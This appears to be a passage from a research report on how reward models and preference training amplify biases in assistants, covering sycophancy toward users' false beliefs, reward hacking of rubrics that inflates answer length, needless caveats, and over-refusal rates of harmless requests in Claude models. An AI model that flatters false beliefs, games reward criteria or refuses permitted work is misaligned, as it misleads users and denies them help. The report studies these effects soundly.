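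The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy is evenly split and almost zero when it nearly always does the same thing. A base policy that used headings in one answer in a thousand would use them in only about one in ninety after training with k at 5. Shapira and colleagues, who define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, conclude that optimisation has almost no sycophancy to amplify if the base policy reliably gives the right answer whatever the user believes.

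When k is small, the direction of change depends only on which group of answers has the higher average score. As k grows, the few best answers can matter more than the average. Suppose every answer with headings scores 1, while 99% of answers without headings score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Headings have the higher average, and with k at 1 they rise from 50% of answers to about 70%. With k at 5, they fall below 1%, because training shifts almost all the probability to the rare answers that score 3. Shapira and colleagues use a similar case to show that increasing k can reverse a trend as well as strengthen it.

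Best-of-N follows a similar rule, with the answer's rank in place of its score. Let U be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Then

change in frequency = N × covariance(behaviour, U^(N−1))

Best-of-8 makes an answer at the 90th percentile about 3.8 times as likely to reach the user, and a median answer one sixteenth as likely. A behaviour therefore spreads if it is common among the highest-scoring answers. How far ahead they score matters only if it changes the ranking, so best-of-8 would give 99.6% headings in the worked example even if headings won only 51% of votes.

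### How votes create the gap in scores

Optimisation can amplify a gap in scores but doesn't create it. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to raters' votes on pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. If the average of these logarithms is positive, agreeing answers get a higher average score than corrections, and weak optimisation makes the assistant more sycophantic.

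This average can differ from the share of votes that agreement wins. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, while the other 5% are so fawning that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 57% of the votes overall, but the average of the logarithms is slightly negative because the logarithms for the fawning answers are so far below zero. Counting votes can therefore give the wrong prediction.

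The result is exact only if the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices. If it fits badly, the link can fail, as Shapira and colleagues showed with a constructed set of four answers. In that set, the average of the logarithms was 0.32 in favour of agreement, but the corrections were ahead by 0.07 in the best-fitting scores. Their general proof assumes the raters' bias is large compared with the reward model's errors.

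Some raters may favour agreement with a false claim because it seems kinder, even if they know the claim is false. Others may hold the same false belief, so the answer that agrees seems right to them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since the prompt contains that person's own misconception. They predict that using separate raters would make assistants less sycophantic, but they haven't tested this.

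*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that the biases of many raters may not cancel out, because raters often work for the same few companies, on similar schedules and with similar material. If the work is distressing, many of them may start to favour the same kind of answer. The paper suggests that strained raters would prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

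Suppose 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive answer. The overall preference for that answer then rises by 3 percentage points, say from 50% to 53%, which means it scores about 0.12 points higher. With k at 5, an assistant that initially gave the supportive answer half the time would then give it about 65% of the time.

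Hiring more raters from the same pool wouldn't remove the shift. The shift would also be hard to measure, because raters who are influenced together provide less evidence than the same number of independent raters. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much evidence as 48 independent raters. Checking whether raters agree with one another wouldn't reveal the problem, and neither would testing the reward model on more labels from the same people.

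All these numbers are hypothetical. The evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate or label harmful content, and nobody has yet shown that strain changes how raters compare answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether a rater's preference for unconditional support grows with exposure to distressing material, but that would require records that companies keep private. The arithmetic also applies to anything else that pushes many raters the same way. For example, a labelling guide that stresses thoroughness too much could shift votes towards long answers.

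### Testing the theory on false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues tested part of their theory with trivia and other factual questions. In one set-up the user suggests a wrong answer, for example by asking whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adding that they think the answer is yes but aren't sure. In another, the user challenges the assistant's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

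For each prompt, the team had a language model write 128 responses, 64 with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored all the responses. These models were trained on human comparisons and ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had a higher average score than the corrections. The share was similar for all three reward models, including the larger ones, and slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant. The models scored corrections higher on average for most prompts, but they favoured agreement often enough to matter.

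The researchers then tested whether the gap in scores predicted the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, then ran best-of-N with responses from a different model. As N increased, the chosen response became more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less likely on prompts where correction had, as the theory predicts.

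They also compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one trained only on sample answers and the other also trained with PPO. The PPO version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism, since the team used existing public models and didn't control the scores that the PPO version was trained on.

Some of the gap may reflect style rather than agreement. Responses written under instructions to support the user may also sound more confident or encouraging, and the team didn't control for length or emotional tone. The even split between agreeing and correcting responses was also artificial. The comparison shows which group scores higher, but an ordinary assistant might agree with false claims much less often, which would leave optimisation less agreement to amplify.

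These experiments start from finished reward models, so they test how a gap in scores affects behaviour, not whether biased votes caused the gap. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would stop it from growing, but they haven't tried it in training.

### How real training differs

Real reward models respond to many qualities at once, which weakens the effect of best-of-N on any one quality much more than it weakens the effect of training. Suppose headings still add 0.49 points, but unrelated differences between answers typically raise or lower the score by about one point. Best-of-8 would then pick an answer with headings about two thirds of the time instead of 99.6%, because an answer without headings can score higher for other reasons. The ideal trained assistant would still use headings in 92% of answers. Its formula multiplies the factor for headings by the factor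 for everything else, so the other qualities don't change how often headings appear.

Real training doesn't reach that ideal. The formulas assume that training finds the best possible assistant for each request separately, but a real assistant uses the same parameters to answer every request. Learning to use headings in how-to answers may therefore change its quick answers too, even if the reward model scores both kinds of answer correctly. Developers can also stop training before the assistant reaches its target. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the target stays the same.

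A real reward model is also less accurate than the one in the example. It learns from a limited number of comparisons, so the value it gives to headings may be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to raters' tastes. A 62% preference could produce a gap of 0.3 or 0.8 points instead of 0.49. With k at 5, a gap of 0.3 would put headings in 82% of answers, and a gap of 0.8 would put them in 98%.

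## Do reward models exaggerate what people like, and do assistants trained on them follow?

Training amplifies any gap in scores, so it matters whether real reward models score lists, length and flattery about as highly as people do. In tests, public reward models rated lists about as highly as people do and jargon much more highly. Older models rewarded length, but some newer ones penalize it. Assistants trained on these scores follow them, most visibly in their use of bold text and lists.

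### Changing one feature at a time

Ordinary answers are a poor test, because a longer answer usually contains more information as well as more words. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead compared two versions of the same answer. Making such a pair is difficult, because a language model asked to add jargon to an answer, for example, rarely changes only that. It may also fix a clumsy sentence or drop a detail, and these changes could affect how a reward model scores the rewrite against the original.

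They therefore rewrote each answer twice. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrote the exaggerated version to take the feature out again. The comparison is between the two rewrites, and the original plays no part. Since both texts have been through GPT-4o's rewriting, most of its side effects should appear in both and cancel out. (The paper's appendix prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery. This is probably a copying slip, but it makes the list pairs harder to check than the others.)

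The team tested each feature with 100 questions. Those for lists, length and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For flattery, the team generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is plainly bad. Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves and recruited paid participants for the rest. Four reward models scored the same pairs, and three automated judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose an answer from each.

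Two measures summarise the results. Skew is how often a model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is how often its preference differs from that of the human majority. A model can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated. If people and a reward model each choose the flattering version in half the pairs, but never in the same pair, their skews are identical and the miscalibration is 100%.

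### Lists, padding and jargon

Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. That average hides large differences. For three of the features, Bharadwaj and colleagues give figures for both people and reward models:

| Exaggerated feature | Pairs in which people chose it | Pairs in which reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists and structure | about 90% | 89.5% |
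| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

People, like the reward models, tend to prefer lists, and miscalibration for structure was only about 13–15%, the lowest of the five. This low figure doesn't show that the models can recognise the exceptions, where people prefer the answer without a list. When people choose the list in nine pairs out of ten, a model that always chose it would disagree with them in only one pair out of ten. A trait becomes over-generalised when a model misses such exceptions.

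The length result helps explain why PRISM and HUMAINE seemed to conflict. GPT-4o was told to make each answer longer and change nothing else, so the extra words were mostly padding. People rejected the longer version about two times in three, while the reward models chose it more than half the time.

Reward models and people disagreed most about vagueness and jargon, with miscalibration above 50% for both. The reward models chose the vague answer in about 61% of pairs. In one example, the vague answer to a question about research on clarification questions has headings such as "Ongoing Challenges" and "Diverse Applications" with almost nothing specific under them. The reward model preferred it to the version with technical details that people chose.

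Flattery showed the opposite pattern, with reward models choosing the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did. People chose it in about half the pairs, which fits the small advantage that Prolific found for sycophancy. The automated judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs, so a developer who replaces human labellers with an automated judge could reward flattery that people's own votes would not have rewarded. GPT-4o was instructed not to be over the top in these rewrites, so the result applies to mild flattery.

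### How much of the gap is real?

Skew measures how often the exaggerated version scores higher, regardless of the margin. A reward model that added 0.01 points for every list would have a skew of 100%, although under the Bradley–Terry formula that lead gives only a 50.25% chance that people would choose the list. Even a perfectly accurate reward model would look extreme on this measure. If each person had a 70% chance of choosing the list in every pair, the model would score the list higher every time, but a majority of three people would choose it in 78% of pairs.

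This can't explain the results for length and jargon. Given people's mild dislike of padding, an accurate reward model would have a skew below 33.7%, but the actual figure was 60.1%. The reward models' figure for jargon, 47.5%, is also on the wrong side of the human figure. Skew doesn't measure the size of the gap in points, which determines how far a feature spreads at a given optimisation pressure.

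Miscalibration has a different weakness, because it treats the human majority as the right answer even when people barely agree. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. The actual rates were 71.9% for length, 74.1% for flattery, 80.7% for structure and 85.7% for vagueness. The option to vote for a tie lowers these rates somewhat, but for length and flattery the winner of a given pair was still close to random, and no reward model could have predicted it well. For these two features, the overall percentages are more reliable than the pair-by-pair disagreement.

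With 100 pairs per feature, the percentages also have a margin of error of up to about 10 points. The differences for length and jargon are much larger than that, but a small difference, such as the one between people and reward models on flattery, may be due to chance.

### What the reward models had learned from

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its answer pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

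People chose the jargon in only 20.9% of the pairs that isolated it, while the reward models favored it in 47.5%, which is not far from the 54.4% in the training pairs. In ordinary data, technical terms often come with expert content. The reward models appear to have rewarded the jargon itself, which people dislike when nothing else comes with it. So the models seem to have exaggerated people's taste for jargon because they learned the data fairly accurately.

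The team also measured how strongly each feature predicted choices in the isolated pairs. They correlated the difference in the amount of the feature between the two versions with which version won. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so people slightly disfavored the exaggerated features while the reward model clearly favored them. These averages are a fair summary, but they combine lists, which people like, with jargon and padding, which they don't.

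### Bold text, emojis and links

Formatting can be tested more cleanly than jargon because a program can remove bold text without changing any words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected answers that contained one kind of formatting, removed it, and had several preference models compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each kind. A model unaffected by the formatting would choose the formatted version about 50% of the time.

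| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (automated judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic (automated judge) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| Zephyr (scores implied by DPO) | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 58% |

Nearly all the reward models score answers with bold text higher, but they differ sharply on emojis. FsfairX, for example, almost always scores an answer lower if it contains an emoji. In its training data, emojis appeared slightly more often in losing answers (0.61%) than in winning ones (0.49%), and bold text appeared slightly more often in winning answers (2.4%) than in losing ones (1.7%). These small differences in rare features became nearly uniform preferences when the trained model compared two otherwise identical answers.

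The table shows a preference for formatting, but not how far it exceeds people's own, because nobody asked people to judge these stripped pairs. The closest human evidence comes from about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, where lists appeared in 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing ones, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 generally favors the same formats as people, but more strongly, and that people don't share its preference for emojis and links. The comparison is rough because people and GPT-4 judged different answers to different prompts.

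The same researchers then showed that a small amount of data can create such a preference. They started with 71,600 comparisons from which they had deleted every answer containing bold text or a list. A reward model trained on these had almost no preference for lists, choosing them 51% of the time. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used a list, with the list version marked as better. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or roughly 100 pairs, the new reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, it chose them 77.5% of the time. Adding the same share of pairs favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

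This worked partly because no other pair in the data contained a list, so the reward model had no examples of lists losing. The two answers in each added pair were also otherwise the same, so only the list could explain the preference. Real datasets contain thousands of lists that lost, but the experiment suggests why rare features are a risk. If emojis appear in only a few hundred comparisons, a handful of enthusiastic labellers can determine how the reward model scores them.

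### Newer reward models and the penalty for length

Developers have known about the bonus for length for years, and some have curated their data to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models for remaining biases. One model, from 2023, is built on a small language model called DeBERTa. The other four are newer and near the top of a public ranking of reward models. Three are from Skywork's second generation and one is from the Allen Institute for AI.

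To test the effect of length, they used grade-school maths problems, whose answers are either right or wrong. Each problem had a correct solution (about 171 words on average), an incorrect one (about 184) and a padded version of the correct one (about 477). Padding the correct solution should not change how often a good reward model chooses it over the incorrect one.

The table's first two columns give these results. The third shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt, and the fourth shows how often the model sided with a wrong answer suggested by the user.

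| Reward model | Chooses the correct solution | Chooses it when padded | Points lost when hedged | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |

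The old model can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to these problems, but it appears accurate when the correct solution is the longer one. The four newer models do worse when the correct solution is padded, giving a shorter, wrong solution the higher score in 29–44% of pairs. Fein and colleagues attribute this to attempts to remove the old bias, which seem to have gone too far. Alternatively, the small model that wrote the padded versions may have introduced mistakes.

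The change is probably specific to some kinds of request. On RewardBench 2, a mixed set of prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, one of the newer models still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a correlation of 0.27 compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Longer answers may deserve higher scores on some of those prompts. When Fein and colleagues had the five reward models score 64 answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score, ignoring its direction, was only 0.10. So a current reward model may penalise a padded maths solution and still give a small bonus to a long conversational reply.

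This also makes the earlier figures weaker evidence about today's training. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were trained on Skywork's first generation of data and favoured padding in 60.1% of pairs, whereas second-generation models penalise it, at least in maths. Companies keep their own reward models private, and those may differ from both.

### Doubt and agreement

Fein and colleagues found that reward models gave hedged answers lower scores, the opposite of what we would expect if caveats spread because reward models favoured them. They put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before answers to questions from four collections covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Adding these words to only the correct answer reduced how often the reward models chose it over an incorrect one by 22.6 percentage points on average.

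The effect was much larger in some cases. On multiple-choice maths, the Skywork Llama model scored the hedged correct answer higher than the confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both versions of an answer were wrong, so doubt was justified, it scored the hedged version higher in fewer than 1% of pairs. The penalty depends on the questions. On a set of plausible-sounding general knowledge questions, the Allen AI model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

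These results concern caveats that express doubt about the answer itself. The padded Berlin answer's advice to "consult a specialist source" expresses no doubt that the Wall fell in 1989. A reward model could penalize expressions of doubt while ignoring or rewarding this kind of advice.

The test of agreement used only questions that each reward model got right when the user offered no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models scored agreement with it highest in 24% to 63% of cases. Even the newer models varied widely, from 24% for one Skywork model to 58% for Allen AI's.

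When the user suggested the right answer, the Allen AI model agreed 99.6% of the time, so its scores closely follow the user's suggestion whether it is right or wrong. DeBERTa agreed only 60% of the time, although it had answered all of these questions correctly without a suggestion. Its scores seem to change unpredictably when a user says anything, and this instability probably explains some of its 63% agreement with wrong answers. The results are most reassuring for the two larger Skywork models, which agreed about 90–96% of the time when the user was right and 24–31% when the user was wrong.

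Together with the results on flattery, this suggests that reward models treat tone and substance differently. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found no stronger preference for agreeable wording in reward models than in people. But a user's stated opinion can change which answer a reward model scores as correct, even on questions it scores correctly when no opinion is given.

### A taste for familiar styles

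A reward model may also respond to an overall writing style that no list of features describes. Fein and colleagues tested this with ten open language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. A language model gives a higher probability to text that resembles its own. For each of 4,800 answers, the researchers took the probability one model gave the text, adjusted it for length, and subtracted the median for the other models. A high result means the answer resembles that model's writing more than the other models' writing.

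They then checked whether answers that sounded like a particular model got higher or lower scores. The correlations were small on average, around 0.1, or about 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked. But for some language models, each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, which corresponds to 4–16% of the variation. The newer reward models were no better than DeBERTa in this respect.

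Fein and colleagues treat this as contamination, since answers from the same families are common in public preference data and a reward model could learn to recognise them. The higher scores may be partly deserved, because if one family writes better answers than another, its style will be associated with higher scores even when the reward model judges only quality. Either way, training on these scores would pull an assistant towards a recognisable house style, including any habits that serve no purpose.

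### From scores to habits

Zhang and colleagues used reward models to train an assistant, Meta's open Llama 3 8B Instruct. The assistant wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the assistant to prefer the highest-ranked answer over the lowest-ranked. They did this separately with each of four reward models: the one trained without any bold text or lists, one that favored bold, one that favored lists, and one that favored both.

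Llama already used bold text and lists heavily, and training with any of the four reward models made it use both more. As expected, it used more bold text when trained with the reward model that favored bold than with the one trained without formatted examples. Surprisingly, the latter also increased lists, though it had neither favored nor penalized them in the test of stripped pairs. The covariance formula allows for this if Llama's formatted answers were also better in other ways that the reward model could detect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing formatted examples from a reward model's training isn't enough. Choosing the best and worst of five answers also amplifies weak preferences, much as best-of-N does.

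A second experiment compared offline and online training, starting from a version of Llama 3 that used much less formatting. In offline training, the assistant wrote all its answers before training began. In online training, it wrote them in thirds and was trained on each third before writing the next. The total number of scored answers was the same for both. Online training increased bold text and lists considerably more than offline training did, and one online round with 20,000 prompts had about as much effect as offline training with 60,000. PPO, which also uses answers written during training, increased formatting more than offline DPO did.

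The effects of successive rounds add up because Zhang and colleagues began each round by replacing the base policy with the assistant from the previous one, so the penalty for drifting started again from zero. In the ideal case, three rounds then have the same effect as one round with k three times as large. Suppose bold text is worth only 0.1 points, k is 5, and half the answers use it at first. One round raises that share to 62%, and three rounds raise it to 82%.

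The same pattern appeared earlier with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a recurring example, in which learned scores rise with length and assistants trained on them become wordier. It cites two papers from 2024, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues), on RLHF, and *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues). The second paper covers a method that uses no separate reward model, so doing without one doesn't avoid the problem.

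### When the reward is a checklist

Some developers now replace the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share it meets, weighted by importance. Every point has a stated reason, so this seems less vague than asking "which answer is better?" *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that training with rubrics can still make answers much longer.

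Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. It then took nearly 13,000 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts and sorted them by what each one asked for. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that reward the absence of something, such as an error or an invented detail, carried 8.6%.

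Under such a rubric, an extra paragraph gains points if it meets a criterion and usually loses nothing if it doesn't. It is also much easier to write down what a good answer should mention than to foresee every way it could ramble.

During training on medical questions, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of disclaimer criteria that the answers met, weighted by importance, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase of any category. Scores on criteria about content and style also rose, while scores on criteria about absence fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

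Mahmoud and colleagues then had three leading language models rate the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The safety rating fell slightly even though the answers contained far more disclaimers. The same three models preferred the trained assistant on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them. This training run used a strong grader, so the problem was mainly the rubrics' criteria.

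No human readers took part, and the rating instructions put long answers at a disadvantage. The judges had to count false claims and rate an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, accurate one. A patient might have liked the longer answers more than these ratings suggest. The instructions may partly explain the fall in the overall rating, but the drop of nearly three points in conciseness is too large for them to explain fully.

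Mahmoud and colleagues stress that the link between longer answers and the rubrics' design is also only a correlation. When they followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting absence criteria was unrelated to length. They haven't repeated the training with more weight on absence criteria, which they would need to do to show that the imbalance caused the growth in length.

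The trained assistant also wrote longer answers to questions without rubrics of this kind. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, its answers grew from 2,067 characters to 3,444. It hadn't trained on those prompts, so it had learned to write longer medical answers in general.

### How long are assistants' answers now?

Experiments on small open models show what training can do, but not how commercial assistants behave. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested 76 assistants on 304 prompts that need only a short answer. The prompts are 126 factual questions like the one about the Berlin Wall, 118 requests for a single line of code, and 60 messages with too little content to answer, such as "help" or a row of dots. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct and clear, then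 counted how many more characters each assistant used.

Even a full sentence has some excess on this measure. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989." is 25 characters longer than "1989". The padded Berlin answer would have an excess of about 500 characters.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, came first, with a median excess of 22.7 characters averaged over the three kinds of prompt. GPT-5.2, from the end of 2025, came ninth with 86.8. The ten best assistants typically added between 28 and 154 characters to a factual answer, which ranges from a complete sentence to a sentence or two of background. Others added much more, and the typical excess varied about tenfold across the 76 assistants. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered with one word, while Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added bullet points about Jupiter's size.

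The same assistant can be terse with one kind of request and wordy with another. Grok 4 Fast added 1.5 characters to a line of code but 153.5 to a fact. GPT-5.2 added about 50 characters to a fact and 190 to its reply to a message it couldn't interpret, where a brief request for clarification would have been enough.

Newer assistants were slightly wordier, but the evidence for a trend is weak. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21, so the date accounts for about 4% of the variation. A correlation that large would appear by chance about one time in nine. The test dates from January 2026, so it doesn't cover assistants released since.

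It also doesn't show what made any assistant wordy, because Borisov and colleagues had no versions from before preference optimisation to compare. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on human preferences too, so such training doesn't always lead to long answers to short questions. The researchers left formatting characters out of their counts, so bold type and bullet marks don't add to the score, though extra words under a heading do.

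Every prompt in the test calls for a short answer, so an assistant that was always brief would do very well. Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks that need detail, such as teaching or step-by-step instructions. Until then, GPT-3.5 Turbo's first place could mean that it recognises when a short answer is enough, or only that it writes less whatever the question.

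## Why do assistants add caveats where none are needed and omit them where they are?

An assistant can add too many caveats of one kind and too few of another because different kinds have different origins. Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to give an answer a lower score when it expresses doubt, so caveats should be getting rare if they spread in the same way as lists. Yet an assistant may still tell someone who asks what year the Berlin Wall fell to consult a specialist.

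### Four kinds of caveat

Suppose someone writes, "I had a cold and flu sachet an hour ago. Can I take two paracetamol tablets for my headache?" Many cold remedies already contain paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US). An assistant might include any of these sentences in its answer:

| Kind of caveat | Example | What the reader might do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated statement of doubt | "Many sachets contain paracetamol, but I can't tell whether yours did." | Read the packet |
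| Relevant warning | "If it did, wait at least four hours, because too much can damage your liver." | Delay the tablets |
| Boilerplate disclaimer | "I'm an AI, and this isn't medical advice." | Probably nothing |
| Vagueness | "Combining medicines can cause problems, depending on many factors." | Nothing in particular |

An assistant's caveats are calibrated when the confidence they express matches how often the assistant is right. If an assistant says "probably" in a hundred answers and about 75 are correct, the word helps readers judge how far to trust those answers. If 99 are correct, the assistant is hedging too much.

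A good answer to the question needs only the first two kinds. It could say: "Check the packet first. If the sachet contained paracetamol, wait until at least four hours after you took it, and have no more than 4 grams in 24 hours. If it didn't, most adults can take the tablets now." Without the statement of doubt, the reader might not check the packet, and without the warning they might take a double dose. Adding "I'm an AI" would change neither decision. The vague sentence sounds like a warning but doesn't answer the reader's question.

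Whether a caveat is needed depends on the reader's situation. "Get medical help" adds little to an answer about the normal dose of paracetamol. But someone who has just swallowed twenty tablets and feels fine needs to read it first, because liver damage from an overdose can take a day or more to cause symptoms.

### Why assistants leave out doubt

According to Fein and colleagues, a good reward model should score a confident correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. Hedging would therefore lower a correct answer's score slightly and raise a wrong answer's score.

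Suppose the assistant has a probability p of being right. Expressing doubt costs a points if the answer is correct and gains b points if it is wrong. Hedging then raises the average score whenever

p < b / (a + b)

Suppose hedging a right answer lowers its score by 0.5 and hedging a wrong answer raises its score by 1. The assistant should then hedge whenever it is less than two thirds sure. But all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested generally preferred the confident version of a wrong answer, so hedging lowers the score however unsure the assistant is. Training on those scores would remove hedges even from the answers that need them most.

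In HUMAINE, better calibrated answers were also slightly less likely to win human votes. If two versions of an answer differed by one standard deviation in measured calibration and the base policy gave them equally often, ideal training with k = 5 would reduce the better calibrated version's share from 50% to about 38%.

Training against needless refusals may make this worse. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward for answering a harmless prompt is the average of two scores. One comes from a language model that checks whether the assistant refused, and the other from the Skywork Llama reward model, which penalised hedging heavily in Fein and colleagues' tests. An assistant trained this way could learn to refuse less but also to express less justified doubt, though nobody has yet measured this.

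### Where unnecessary caution comes from

Training assistants to refuse harmful requests can also make them refuse harmless ones that look similar. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested a method called Deep Alignment on ordinary questions, such as maths and coding problems, and on safe prompts containing alarming words. Models using Deep Alignment often refused at least 10% of these harmless requests. The paper promotes a rival method, so its researchers had a stake in the comparison. But that method caused almost no needless refusals, which suggests that safety training doesn't have to produce many.

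Companies also add caution after training through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Before releasing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic changed the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer product, to emphasise that Claude can't diagnose mental health conditions and should point people towards licensed professionals. Such an instruction can lead an assistant to add caveats that no rater ever preferred.

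Cautious sample answers could be another source, because a habit can survive preference training without being rewarded. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of the medical answers an assistant learned to imitate end with "see your doctor". If that sentence doesn't change the reward model's score and isn't linked to anything else that raises it, ideal preference optimisation leaves the sentence in 80% of answers. Even if the sentence lowers the score by 0.2 points, training with k at 5 still leaves it in about 60%. Raters may well be close to indifferent, since cautionary phrases barely changed people's ratings in PRISM.

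Rubrics can also reward disclaimers directly, as they did in Scale AI's medical training, and they rarely penalize unnecessary advice to see a doctor.

Vagueness probably has a different cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their reward models preferred vague answers more often than not, and they suggest that vague statements lose fewer comparisons because they are harder to prove wrong. In their example about exercise, the specific answer is that exercise "reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk", and the vague one is that it "supports health, and enhances well-being". A labeler could check the first claim and find a mistake, but could hardly find one in the second.

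Bharadwaj and colleagues haven't tested this explanation. They themselves preferred the specific answers, but they were reading about their own field. A labeler who can't check the details may prefer an answer that covers everything loosely.

### How often do assistants refuse harmless requests?

Researchers have measured needless refusals far more often than needless warnings. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses two common tests, with 962 prompts from OR-Bench across ten sensitive categories and 214 safe prompts from XSTest. These tests cover requests like how to kill a frozen computer program. A language model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count as failures.

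Anthropic runs its own version, with harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. A second set of prompts contains harmful requests, for which a response passes if it doesn't help with the harm. In the system card (a report of safety tests) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic compares models with and without the claude.ai system prompt:

| Model | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, no system prompt | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai |
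|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

All four models refused more harmless requests on claude.ai than without a system prompt. For Fable 5.1, this is good evidence that the system prompt itself adds caution, because both tests used the same model in "thinking" mode.

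Users may see more refusals than these figures suggest, because Anthropic ran the tests without the separate filters it uses in its products. For example, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters block more defensive coding work than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, but less than Fable 5's did.

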